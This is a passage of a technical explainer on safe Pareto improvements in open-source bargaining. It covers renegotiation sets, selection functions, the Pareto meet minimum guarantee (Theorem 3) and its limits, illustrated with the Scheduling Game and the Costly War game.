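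Proposition 2 also assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously and know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that if one player moves first, its decision whether to include a clause could reveal private information to the other. Suppose war would ruin some countries and only damage others, and each country alone knows which applies to it. The countries facing ruin have the most to gain from a fallback, so if adding a clause takes some effort, they may be the only ones to add it. A rival that sees the clause can then infer that war would ruin the country, and demand more. This response violates the first part of the no-punishment assumption, even though the rival isn't punishing the clause itself.

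If every country included a clause, having one would reveal nothing about a country. The tie-breaking rule therefore also helps here, because it leads even countries with little to gain to include one. Simultaneous submission doesn't remove the problem by itself, because a program can be written in advance to demand more from any opponent with a clause. The model removes the problem by assuming that everyone already knows everyone's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that SPIs can also be constructed when payoffs are private, using an earlier framework by DiGiovanni and Clifton, but they leave this to future work.

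## How the parties settle on one fallback

The renegotiation program described so far replaces a collision only if both players' clauses specify the same fallback. Usually several fallbacks would improve on the collision and the players rank them differently, so they can disagree over fallbacks just as they did over slots. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each player accept a range of fallbacks that depends on the other player's program.

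### Rival fallbacks

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this difficulty the SPI selection problem. In their desert example, one safe improvement turns a war between Aliceland and Bobbesia into a harmless standoff between unarmed leaders. Suppose another also prevents the war but lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. Both countries prefer either improvement to war, but Aliceland wants the annexation and Bobbesia wants the standoff. In other cases, the players may not know which improvement they prefer. If one mostly makes war less bad and another mostly improves the remaining outcomes, the players have to estimate how likely war is, which safe improvements were supposed to make unnecessary.

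Lotteries raise the same problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an informal account of the work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, presents a hypothetical case in which one party will accept only a lottery with the same odds as the war, and the other only a lottery with even odds. In the earlier example of the two kingdoms, the first lottery is worth 6 million gold pieces to the stronger side and 4 million to the weaker, and the even lottery is worth 5 million to each. Both sides would gain from either lottery, but if each insists on the one it prefers, they fight.

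Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two ways to settle on one safe improvement. If the game is symmetric, a symmetric improvement may stand out, as slot 3 does in the Scheduling Game. Alternatively, a player can be compliant, accepting any safe improvement the other side demands as long as it can't be safely improved further. The compliant player still does better than in a collision. But in the Scheduling Game, a compliant player 1 would let player 2 replace the collision with a meeting at slot 2, which is as good for player 2 as if player 1 had yielded. DiGiovanni and colleagues want a solution that doesn't require such compliance.

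### Accepting more than one fallback

The first change lets each clause declare a renegotiation set of all the fallbacks the player would accept in place of a given collision. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a fallback from the overlap.

Suppose both players insist on their own slots and the assistants are about to miss each other. Player 1 would most like to meet at slot 1, but prefers slot 3 to no meeting. Player 1 thinks player 2 will probably accept only slots 2 and 3, but may accept all three. The table gives player 1's payoff.

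| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3 | Player 2 accepts all three slots |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1 only** | 0 | 3 |
| **Slot 3 only** | 1 | 1 |
| **Slots 1 and 3** | 1 | 3 |

If player 1 can name only one fallback, it has to guess which kind of opponent it faces. If it can accept both slots 1 and 3, it does as well in each column as it would with the better guess. When player 2 accepts all three slots, the overlap is slots 1 and 3, and the programs choose slot 1 because it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2.

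Player 1 has good reason to leave slot 2 out. If player 2 accepts only slots 2 and 3, adding slot 2 would gain player 1 nothing, since player 1 gets 1 from either slot. If player 2 accepts all three, adding slot 2 would put both slots 1 and 2 in the overlap. Neither of these is better for both players, so player 1 might end up with 1 instead of 3.

### When a wider set backfires

Player 1 has less reason to leave out slot 2 if player 2 might accept nothing else. If player 2 accepts only slot 2, player 1 gets 1 by including it in its set and 0 by leaving it out. If player 1 has to declare the same set against every opponent, it has to weigh this gain against the possible loss from including slot 2.

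| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts slot 2 only | Player 2 accepts all three slots |
|---|---|---|
| **Slots 1 and 3** | 0 | 3 |
| **All three slots** | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| **Slots 1 and 3, and also slot 2 if player 2 accepts nothing else** | 1 | 3 |

If the players also consider lotteries, adding even slot 3 can hurt player 1. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, player 1 adds an outcome that gives each player a payoff of 1. Suppose player 1's set contains a gamble but not slot 3. In the gamble, a coin toss decides whether the assistants meet at slot 1 or miss each other, so it is worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If the opponent accepts both the gamble and slot 3, player 1 expects 1.5, and adding slot 3 might reduce this to 1. If the opponent accepts slot 3 but not the gamble, adding slot 3 raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1.

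Player 1 can solve this by making the set conditional on player 2's program, as in the last row of the table, so that it adds a fallback only against opponents where the addition helps. But a conditional concession can also reward stubbornness. If player 2 foresees that player 1 will accept slot 2 when nothing else is on offer, player 2 has a reason to offer nothing else. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore recommend adding only fallbacks that leave the other player little to gain from holding out in this way. In the Scheduling Game, this rules out any fallback that raises player 2's payoff from 0 to more than 1.

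### The revised program, line by line

Each player now has a set-valued renegotiation function. Player 1's function, RN₁, takes player 2's function, RN₂, and the default outcome, â, and returns a set of outcomes. As before, no replacement may leave a player worse off, and at least one replacement must leave someone better off.

With d₁ and d₂ as the two defaults, player 1's program receives player 2's program, p₂, and proceeds as follows.

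1. It checks whether p₂ has the same form, a default with a set-valued renegotiation function. If not, it plays d₁(p₂) and stops.
2. It works out the default outcome, â = (d₁(d₂), d₂(d₁)).
3. It computes both renegotiation sets, RN₁(RN₂, â) and RN₂(RN₁, â), and finds the outcomes that they have in common. These form the agreement set, I.
4. It checks whether I is empty. If it is, â stays as it was.
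5. If I is not empty, it applies a shared rule called the selection function, sel, and replaces â with sel(I).
6. It plays player 1's part of â.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. The original renegotiation program is the case where each set contains exactly one outcome and doesn't depend on the other player's function. The main difference is in the third step, where the new program checks whether the two sets overlap instead of requiring the two clauses to specify the same outcome.

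If both players insist in the Scheduling Game, the second step computes that the assistants would go to slots 1 and 2. If player 1's set is slots 1 and 3 and player 2's is slots 2 and 3, the agreement set contains only slot 3, so both assistants go there. If the assistants would already meet at slot 1 by default, no other slot is at least as good for both players, so they still meet at slot 1. In every case, the result is at least as good for both players as the default outcome, because neither player's set can contain an outcome that is worse for that player.

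The third step could loop forever. RN₁ takes RN₂ as an input and RN₂ takes RN₁, so if each began by running the other in full, neither would finish. Programs are usually assumed to halt, so the players must write functions that do. For example, player 1 could work out what player 2 would accept from an imaginary opponent whose set is always slots 1 and 3, and add slot 2 if player 2 would accept neither. Because the imaginary opponent's set is fixed, player 2's function doesn't need to run player 1's.

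### Picking one outcome from the overlap

A selection function takes a set of outcomes and returns one that is efficient within that set. The set must be closed, which guarantees that such an outcome exists. For example, the set of outcomes that give player 2 a payoff below 1 may have no efficient member, because there is always a slightly higher payoff that is still below 1.

Often only one pair of payoffs is efficient within the overlap, so every selection function leads to it. Suppose the players allow lotteries over meetings, and each accepts any improvement that gives the other player no more than some limit. If both limits are 1, the only efficient pair gives each player 1. If both limits are 2, it gives each player 2, which they can get by tossing a fair coin between slots 1 and 2.

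If both limits are 2.5, the players can't both get that much, because no outcome of the Scheduling Game pays them more than 4 in total. The efficient outcomes in the overlap now range from 2.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2 to 1.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. The selection function matters here because both players have accepted more than an efficient agreement required.

DiGiovanni and colleagues require the selection function to be transitive. Suppose it picks outcome x from an agreement set, and the players then add outcomes that are each at least as good as x for everyone. A transitive function must now pick something that is also at least as good as x for everyone. Even a rule that seems fair can violate this requirement. An example is the rule "choose the efficient outcome with the smallest gap between the players' payoffs", applied to these three fallbacks.

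| Fallback | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Coin toss between slot 1 and no meeting** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the agreement set contains only slot 3 and the coin toss. Both are efficient within the set, and the rule picks slot 3. If both players also accept slot 2, which is better than slot 3 for player 2 and no worse for player 1, slot 3 is no longer efficient within the set. The rule then picks the coin toss, because it has a smaller gap than slot 2. Adding an outcome that player 2 prefers to slot 3 therefore lowers player 2's payoff from 1 to 0.5.

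A player who foresaw this would keep its renegotiation set narrow. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a similar case, in which Alice and Bob both widen their sets and the rule then moves them to an outcome that favours Alice. Bob would have done better not to widen his set. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore need transitivity to show that players lose nothing by widening their sets when they already had an agreement.

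Transitive rules are easy to construct. The players can rank all possible outcomes in advance, placing each outcome above those it improves on, and pick the highest-ranked member of any agreement set. If they then add outcomes that are at least as good as the current choice, either the choice stays the same or one of the additions replaces it. Choosing the highest total payoff, with a fixed way of breaking ties, is such a rule, and it would pick slot 2 from the table. But the total depends on the scales used to measure each player's payoffs, so the players would have to agree on those too. Choosing whatever is best for player 1, and breaking ties in favour of player 2, is also transitive and needs no common scale, but player 2 seems unlikely to propose it.

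### Whether the players would fight over the rule

DiGiovanni and colleagues claim that the players need to choose the same selection function but don't care which one, even if it favors one of them. This would make the choice a pure coordination problem.

This is surprising at first, because each player seems to have an obvious favourite rule. Suppose again that each player's limit on the other's payoff is 2.5. Under a rule that favours player 1, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 1.5. A rule that favours player 2 swaps these payoffs.

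The players can compensate for any change of rule by changing their renegotiation sets. Let S be the agreement set under the old rule, sel. If the players have to use a new rule, sel′, each can declare a set that contains only sel(S), the outcome the old rule would have chosen. Their sets then overlap only at sel(S), so sel′ must choose it. The players can therefore reach the same outcomes under every rule.

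In the example, player 1 can do this alone. Under the rule that favours player 2, player 1 lowers its limit on player 2's payoff from 2.5 to 1.5. The only efficient outcome left in the overlap then pays 2.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2, just as under the rule that favoured player 1. This adjustment must be conditional to leave all other results unchanged. Against a tougher player 2, whose limit on player 1's payoff is 1, the original limits give 1 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2 under either rule. Lowering player 1's limit in that case would reduce player 2's payoff by 1 without increasing player 1's.

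DiGiovanni and colleagues turn this into an argument about incentives by imagining an extended game. Each player submits a program for every possible selection function, always with the same default. At the same time, one player, chosen arbitrarily, names a selection function, and the others then announce theirs in turn. If all the announcements match, the programs written for that function run. Otherwise, the defaults run. If the other players expect the same results whichever function they use, they have no reason to reject the one the first player named.

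The argument depends on players expecting the same distribution of outcomes under each possible rule. The translation shows that they can reach the same outcomes under every rule, but not that they will. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this expectation is reasonable. Informally, the reason is that a player whom the rule treats badly can choose its sets to avoid the cases in which it would do badly, so nobody should expect opponents to bargain more or less aggressively because the rule has changed.

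That is plausible for players who work out a separate strategy for every rule, but less so for players who rely on habits or round numbers. If both keep their limits at 2.5 under every rule, each loses 1 when the rule favours the other side, so they have a conflict over which rule to use. Even a small tendency to leave the limits unchanged would give each player some preference between the rules.

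A player in the extended game might accept even a function it dislikes, because rejecting it leads to the default outcome, which may be a collision. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that the players are indifferent either. A better test is whether they would care who names the function. They would compete for that role unless everyone bargains equally hard under every rule.

### If the parties never meet on one rule

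Players who are indifferent between fallbacks still have to choose the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to choosing a programming language for programs that check each other's text. The players may not care which language they use, but the programs work only if they are all written in the same one.

In the ordinary program game, the players submit everything simultaneously, so none of them can hear another's choice first. If ten selection functions seem equally natural and each player picks one at random, they match only one time in ten. The extended game solves this by letting the later players hear the first player's choice before they announce their own.

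If the players' programs use different selection functions, the first step doesn't recognise them as compatible and the clauses have no effect. Each program falls back on its default, and two players who both insist still miss each other, however widely their renegotiation sets overlap. Removing this check would not help. If the overlap contained slots 1 and 2, player 1's program might select slot 1 while player 2's selected slot 2, and the assistants would still miss each other. In other games, if each player carried out their part of a different fallback, the result could be worse than the original collision, so the clause would no longer be safe.

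The players may still find a common selection function more easily than a common fallback. A fallback that stands out may be unacceptable to one side, whereas a selection function needs only to stand out, if the players really are indifferent. One function can also serve many disputes, so designers could adopt it as a standard before they know which disputes will arise or which side it will favour. The players would still have to declare sets that overlap, because the function only chooses from the overlap. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page still treats the selection problem as one of three obstacles to individual agents choosing safe Pareto improvements.

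## The minimum payoff that renegotiation can guarantee

Renegotiation sets prevent a collision only if they overlap, so players who each accept only their own favourite as a fallback still collide. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each player has a reason to accept certain further fallbacks, and that players who do so will always have one in common. If this argument is right, each player gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least, and the players don't have to agree on a fallback beforehand.

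### The Pareto meet minimum

This floor is the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes of the base game. Player i's part of the PMM is

mᵢ = min { uᵢ(a) : a in E },

and the PMM is the payoff pair (m₁, m₂). The two minimums normally come from different outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, player 1's worst efficient outcome is a meeting at slot 2 and player 2's is a meeting at slot 1. Each of these pays the disappointed player 1. Lotteries between the two slots are also efficient, but they pay each player at least 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), which is exactly what slot 3 pays.

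*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses a second example, the Costly War game. Aliceland and Bobbesia must divide a territory worth 100. They can agree on any split, but if they don't, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. This most naturally means that war leaves each country with −50. If it left each with 0, there would be nothing for the guarantee to improve.

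Every split is efficient, and each country's worst split gives it nothing, so the PMM is (0, 0). War gives both countries less than 0, so each would rather hand over the whole territory than fight.

The countries may still fight, for the same reason that the assistants in the Scheduling Game fail to meet. If each country thinks the other will probably choose a strategy that concedes only to a demand for the whole territory, both will demand all of it.

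### Why the guarantee stops there

Suppose both countries propose the same fallback, which is better for each than war, and otherwise bargain as before. Like any renegotiation clause, the fallback makes no difference if the bargaining succeeds and helps both countries if it fails.

The argument so far supports a fallback of 50 each just as well as one of 0 each. The two cases differ in whether the countries would go on bargaining in the same way. The table shows Aliceland's position when it knows what Bobbesia demands.

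| Bobbesia demands | Aliceland gets by accepting | Aliceland gets by refusing: war | Aliceland gets by refusing: fallback of 0 each | Aliceland gets by refusing: fallback of 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 50 |

With a fallback of 50 each, Aliceland would refuse all three demands, and nobody would accept 40. A country that offered this fallback would give up any chance of a deal better than 50. If the fallback is the PMM instead, Aliceland never gets more by refusing than by accepting, even if Bobbesia demands the whole territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the PMM as the most efficient point a player can offer without expecting to risk a worse deal, however aggressively the players bargain.

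The table assumes that Aliceland knows the demand it faces. A country that has to guess may still gamble more readily when failure has a payoff of 0 instead of −50, so the PMM does not determine whether fallbacks make bargaining tougher.

### What each player adds

The PMM is a pair of payoffs, but a renegotiation set contains outcomes, and the right ones to add depend on what would happen without them. DiGiovanni and colleagues define the Pareto meet projection, or PMP, for this purpose. For player i, with j as the other player, PMPᵢ(a) is the set of outcomes b that satisfy two conditions:

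1. uᵢ(b) ≥ max { mᵢ, uᵢ(a) }
2. uⱼ(b) = max { mⱼ, uⱼ(a) }

Player i's payoff can rise as far as the game allows. The other player's payoff rises to its PMM level if it was below that level, and otherwise stays the same. The table gives some projections in the Scheduling Game, assuming the players can use lotteries.

| Payoffs without the addition | Player 1 adds outcomes that pay | Player 2 adds outcomes that pay | Payoffs in both projections |
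|---|---|---|---|
| **0, 0** (no meeting) | 1 to 3 for player 1, exactly 1 for player 2 | exactly 1 for player 1, 1 to 3 for player 2 | 1, 1 |
| **1.5, 0.5** (coin toss between slot 1 and no meeting) | 1.5 to 3 for player 1, exactly 1 for player 2 | exactly 1.5 for player 1, 1 to 2.5 for player 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| **1.5, 1.5** (slots 1 and 2 with probability 3/8 each, otherwise no meeting) | 1.5 to 2.5 for player 1, exactly 1.5 for player 2 | exactly 1.5 for player 1, 1.5 to 2.5 for player 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

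The projections raise the players' payoffs only as far as the PMM. After a missed meeting, the two projections have only the payoffs of slot 3 in common. In the last row, both players already get more than the PMM, and the projections share no payoffs that are better for them, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would pay each player 2.

Player 1 could lower its own payoff by also accepting the coin toss that pays 2 each. Suppose player 2 is willing to accept slots 1 and 3. If player 1 accepts only the same two slots, they meet at slot 1, and player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 also accepts the coin toss, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by withdrawing slot 1 and accepting the coin toss instead, which lowers player 1's payoff from 3 to 2. The outcomes in player 1's projection don't give player 2 this incentive, because after a missed meeting they all pay player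 2 exactly 1.

The guarantee would hold if each player added only the outcome in its projection that is worst for itself, slot 3 in this example. DiGiovanni and colleagues add the whole projection because a player who accepts that outcome will plausibly also accept outcomes that are better for itself and no different for the other side.

### The extended program and its assumptions

A program's PMP-extension has the same default as the original program and accepts every fallback that the original accepts. It also computes the outcome that the original program would have reached against the same opponent, including any renegotiation, and accepts player i's projection of that outcome.

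Suppose player 1 insists on slot 1 and accepts only slot 1 as a fallback. The table shows player 1's payoff against three opponents who insist on slot 2 and accept different fallbacks.

| Player 2 accepts | Original program | PMP-extension |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 2 only** | 0 | 0 |
| **Slots 2 and 3** | 0 | 1 |
| **All three slots** | 3 | 3 |

Against the opponent who accepts slots 2 and 3, the original program fails to reach an agreement, so the extension adds slot 3 and the assistants agree on it. Against the opponent who accepts everything, the original program already gets slot 1. No other payoffs satisfy the two conditions for player 1's projection of that outcome, so the set excludes slot 3 and slot 1 cannot be displaced by it. The renegotiation sets therefore have to be conditional on the other player's program.

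The table takes each opponent's set as fixed, but an opponent's set can also depend on player 1's. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore need a two-part assumption about how opponents respond, Assumption 8. In both parts, "clause" means a set-valued renegotiation clause, and a player considers a program possible if it is in the support of that player's belief.

Under **Assumption 8(i)**, players are certain that nobody will punish the use of a renegotiation clause. Suppose program pᵢ has no such clause, and either belongs to a subjective equilibrium or is considered possible by player j. Then pᵢ responds to every program pⱼ with a clause as it would to that program's default dⱼ, that is, pᵢ(pⱼ) = pᵢ(dⱼ).

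**Assumption 8(ii) (certainty that nobody will punish the extension).** Let pⱼ be a program with a clause that player i considers possible, and let pᵢ be any program with a clause. Let RNᵢ and RNⱼ be their renegotiation functions, RNᵢ⁺ the renegotiation function in the PMP-extension of pᵢ, and a(p) the outcome that pᵢ and pⱼ reach together. The assumption is that for every outcome a, RNⱼ(RNᵢ⁺, a) = RNⱼ(RNᵢ, a) ∪ V for some V ⊆ PMPᵢ(a(p)).

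The first part repeats the no-punishment assumption from the simpler renegotiation programs. Under the second, if player i extends its program, player j still accepts everything it would otherwise have accepted, and anything else it accepts comes from player i's projection. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify this by arguing that the extension offers no outcome better for j and worse for i than the one they would have reached anyway, so player j has no reason to retaliate. Lukas Finnveden has questioned that justification.

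### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 applies to any program game, any transitive selection function and any beliefs that satisfy Assumption 8. The base game also needs continuous action sets, which in practice means that the players can use joint lotteries, so that no projection is empty. Take a subjective equilibrium in which at least one player gets less than its PMM payoff, and replace every player's program with its PMP-extension. The theorem then makes two claims:

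1. Every player gets at least its PMM payoff.
2. The extended programs are a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs.

The proof begins by treating every program as having a clause, because by Assumption 8(i) a program without one behaves the same as a program with the same default and a clause that accepts nothing. Such a clause breaks the rule that a renegotiation function must improve at least one outcome, but relaxing the rule here does no harm.

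Next, the proof shows that player 1 never loses by extending its program. Fix an opponent that player 1 considers possible, and let a be the outcome that player 1's original program reaches against it.

**If the opponent accepts nothing in PMP₁(a),** the additions do not change the outcome. Assumption 8(ii) rules out any other change in the opponent's set, so the agreement set stays the same.

If the opponent accepts something in PMP₁(a) and the original programs had already reached an agreement, the agreement set now contains its old members and some new ones, each at least as good as a for both players. Because the selection function is transitive, it must choose something at least as good as a for both.

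If the opponent accepts an outcome in PMP₁(a) but the original programs had no agreement, the new agreement set contains only outcomes from PMP₁(a), all of which are at least as good for both players as the default outcome a.

Player 1 therefore does at least as well with the extension against every opponent it considers possible. If the original program was a best choice given player 1's beliefs, the extension is too. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

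We still need to show that two extended programs reach the PMM. Suppose the original programs lead to outcome a and extending only one of them would not change this, as in the Scheduling Game when each player accepts only its own slot. If both players extend, player 1 adds PMP₁(a) and player 2 adds PMP₂(a). The two projections share an outcome (slot 3 in the example) that pays each player the larger of its PMM payoff and its payoff from a. The selection function can't choose a, because the shared outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither. The outcome it chooses instead is in at least one of the projections and pays both players at least the PMM.

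DiGiovanni and colleagues use this step without requiring that neither extension change the outcome on its own, so their definitions allow an exception. Suppose both players insist, but player 1 is mistakenly sure that player 2 will accept only slot 2 as a fallback, and therefore accepts only slot 2 itself. Player 2 makes the opposite mistake and accepts only slot 1. Each player then accepts only the other's favourite slot, so no fallback is acceptable to both.

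| Who extends | Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | slot 2 | slot 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 2 only** | slot 2 | slot 1 and PMP₂ of no meeting, which includes slot 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 only** | slot 2 and PMP₁ of no meeting, which includes slot 1 | slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Both** | slot 2 | slot 1 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, player 1's extension computes how the original program would do against player 2's extended program. The result is a meeting at slot 2, so the extension adds nothing. Player 2's extension likewise computes a meeting at slot 1 and adds nothing, so the two sets stay as far apart as at the start. The players' beliefs don't violate Assumption 8, because each expects an opponent whose set never changes.

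This result requires an unusual pair of players, each of whom accepts the other's favourite but nothing in between. It also wouldn't arise if the definition had both players add their projections of the outcome that the two original programs would have reached, because both sets would then contain slot 3. But the theorem as stated needs a slightly stronger premise.

### Why indifferent players must accept more

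As with the simpler clause, the proof shows only that the extension never lowers a player's expected payoff. The PMM is guaranteed only if indifferent players accept the additional fallbacks, and DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that they do.

A similar argument could support much less generous additions. Player 1 could add only its own favourite outcome to its set, and this too would never lower its expected payoff. If both players did this, the sets still wouldn't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who does this still loses nothing by adding its projection as well, so an indifferent player should add both. The tie-breaking rule stops at the projection because a player is no longer indifferent about accepting anything more generous. The other player might respond by withdrawing an outcome that the first player prefers, as in the coin toss example.

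### How low the floor can be

The PMM depends only on the efficient outcomes, not on how bad a breakdown would be. Suppose a war over the territory gave each country 20 instead of −50. Giving all the territory to either side would still be efficient, so the PMM would still be (0, 0), which is less than each country gets from war. The theorem would therefore not guarantee any improvement over war, even though an even split would give each country 30 more. Excluding the splits that either country likes less than war would not help, because the worst remaining split for each country would give it 20, the same as war.

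The earlier example of the two kingdoms is of this kind, because even war leaves both sides with a positive expected payoff. If they can divide the prize however they like, the PMM is (0, 0), so Theorem 3 does not guarantee that they will agree on the lottery that would avoid the cost of war.

Outcomes that nobody expects can also lower the floor. Suppose the Scheduling Game has two more slots, one that pays 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and another that reverses these payoffs. Both are efficient because no outcome pays the players more than 4 in total, so the PMM drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which is what a missed meeting pays. Slot 3 is still available and still pays each player 1, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything better than a missed meeting.

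Even where the PMM is well above the conflict payoff, the fallback may contain some conflict. In the Costly War game, the countries' total payoff is 100 under every split and −100 under war. A lottery over these outcomes can average a total of 0 only if it leads to war half the time. For example, a coin toss between war and an even split gives each country an expected payoff of 0. Unless there is a harmless outcome that is as bad for them as this coin toss, such as leaving the territory empty, countries that renegotiate to the PMM still fight half of the wars they would otherwise have fought.

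The fallback leads to conflict less often when the conflict is more destructive. If war gave each country a payoff of −950, a lottery that averages 0 for each would lead to war only 5 per cent of the time. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* draws a stronger conclusion about mutually assured destruction. It argues that two parties will avoid total annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than suffer it. That follows if they have a harmless way to reach the PMM. Otherwise, the theorem limits their expected losses but leaves a small chance of annihilation.

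### Why more rounds don't raise the floor

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that the same assumptions don't guarantee a higher payoff. For example, with a single round of renegotiation, if Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will accept a fallback that gives Aliceland the whole territory, Aliceland has no incentive to accept anything that gives Bobbesia more than 0. Bobbesia may be just as optimistic about Aliceland, in which case neither offers the other more than the PMM.

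Repeating renegotiation may still leave players barely above the PMM. In iterated renegotiation, the programs go through the procedure a fixed number of times, and the outcome of each round becomes the default for the next. Proposition 5 covers games in which no two players can get their best payoffs together, with some technical conditions on the feasible payoffs. It shows that for any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small, there is a subjective equilibrium in which every round but the last is certain to bring a strict improvement and the players still finish within that margin.

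DiGiovanni and colleagues explain this with an example in which each player expects the other to offer more each round. In a ten-round version of the Costly War game, suppose Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will let it have up to 9.9 in the first round, 19.8 in the second and so on, reaching 99 in the last. Aliceland offers Bobbesia up to 0.1 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and so on, reaching 1 in the last, and expects to finish with 99. A larger final offer couldn't raise Aliceland's payoff and might lower it. Bobbesia has the same beliefs about Aliceland and makes the same small offers.

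| Round | Payoffs that Aliceland expects (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 5 | 49.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 10 | 99, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries reach an agreement in every round, and both gain each time, but they still finish with 1 each out of a territory worth 100. If they can only reach those payoffs through a lottery between war and a split, they go to war 49 per cent of the time. With final offers of 0.01, they would finish even closer to the PMM. Neither country expects the other to change its offers in response to its own, so the no-punishment assumption holds throughout.

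These beliefs are extreme, and Proposition 5 doesn't imply that real negotiators would finish near the PMM. Players who expect tougher opponents may offer much more. But a theorem that guaranteed more than the PMM would have to exclude these optimistic beliefs. Assumption 8 doesn't exclude them, because it restricts only how a player expects others to respond to its additions, not how generous it expects them to be.

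### Earlier results about the same floor

The name "Pareto meet" comes from work on cheap talk, which is non-binding conversation before a game. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, examined the common hypotheses that communication leads to a Nash equilibrium and that any equilibrium it leads to is efficient, for two-player games in which the players know each other's payoffs. He rejected the strong version of each hypothesis but proved a weaker result that if the players are in equilibrium and communicate for a long time, each gets at least its payoff from the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

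Rabin's floor equals the PMM in the Scheduling Game, but the two can differ because Rabin counted only equilibria. In the version of the Costly War game where war gives each country 20, a country that can always choose to fight gets at least 20 in any equilibrium. The PMM is 0 because it also counts efficient splits that such a country would refuse.

Rabin's guarantee depends on what the players know about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues distinguish two of his concepts. In a negotiated equilibrium, the players know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomization, and each gets at least its PMM payoff in a bargaining problem. Under negotiated rationalizability, the players can be wrong about each other, and the guarantee no longer holds. Subjective equilibrium is closer to the second concept. Theorem 3 is therefore meant to restore the guarantee for players who can be wrong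 about each other, by letting them make conditional commitments instead of only talking and by assuming that nobody punishes the offer of a fallback.

Rabin's original model, which he circulated as a working paper in 1991, allows the players to agree on any Nash equilibrium. In his later paper, *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, they negotiate only over a focal set, the equilibria that stand out to them, and he explores how this can make the result more efficient. The same restriction would help in the enlarged Scheduling Game, where the worst remaining efficient meeting would again give a payoff of 1 if both players disregarded the two lopsided slots.

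Santos (1991) studied announcements made in sequence, whereas earlier work by Farrell had the players speak simultaneously. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Santos (2000) found results analogous to Rabin's for players who take turns. Crawford, in *Let's talk it over*, replaced Rabin's assumptions of equilibrium and rationalizability with level-k thinking, in which players reason only a limited number of steps about each other. His analysis supports only some of Farrell's and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language.

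A separate line of work began in 2013 with proposals by Yudkowsky and Armstrong for bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness. The connection with the PMM is easy to see if each agent refuses to let the other have more than it considers fair. Suppose Aliceland thinks a fair split gives Bobbesia 40, and Bobbesia thinks a fair split gives Aliceland 45. If each accepts any fallback that keeps the other within the limit it has set, Aliceland gets 45, Bobbesia gets 40, and they lose 15 through their disagreement. If each believes it deserves the whole territory, both limits are 0 and they end up at the PMM.

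According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Yudkowsky presented a joint procedure that guarantees the PMM when everyone uses it, but did not prove that each agent would choose to take part. A 2022 proposal by a writer known as Diffractor uses the PMM as the starting point for cooperative bargaining, but leaves open how the agents would come to use the same bargaining solution.

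## Whether offering a fallback invites harder bargaining

A party that would lose heavily if negotiations failed has good reason to accept an unattractive offer, and a fallback weakens that reason. If both sides expect a tolerable outcome when talks fail, each may hold out where it would otherwise have conceded. The fallback then causes some of the failures whose harm it was meant to reduce. Insurers call this effect moral hazard, as when people take less care once someone else covers the damage. Theorem 3 relies on Assumption 8, which rules out one form of this response, but the argument for that assumption has been criticized.

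### A fallback that turns an agreement into a failure

In the Costly War game, two countries divide a territory worth 100, and war leaves each with −50. Alice and Bob negotiate for the two sides. Bob can accept 40 or insist on 60. Alice has submitted one of two programs, and Bob doesn't know which. The firm program always demands 60. The yielding program also demands 60, except that it settles for 40 against an opponent who will insist on 60 whatever it demands. Bob assigns probability q to the yielding program. Writing a program that reads Alice's code first wouldn't help him, because the yielding program settles for 40 only against an opponent who would have insisted on 60 regardless.

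If Bob accepts 40, he gets 40 from either program. If he insists, he gets 60 from the yielding program, and the negotiation with the firm one fails. Let f be what failure pays him. Insisting is then better for Bob when

60q + f(1 − q) > 40, that is, when q > (40 − f) / (60 − f).

If failure leads to war, f is −50 and the threshold is 90/110, or about 0.82. If failure leads to a fallback that pays each side 0, which is the PMM of this game, the threshold drops to 40/60, or about 0.67. The table shows Bob's expected payoff for three values of q.

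| Chance that Alice yields | Bob accepts 40 | Bob insists, and failure means war | Bob insists, and failure means the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 40 | 16 | 36 |
| **0.75** | 40 | 32.5 | 45 |
| **0.90** | 40 | 49 | 54 |

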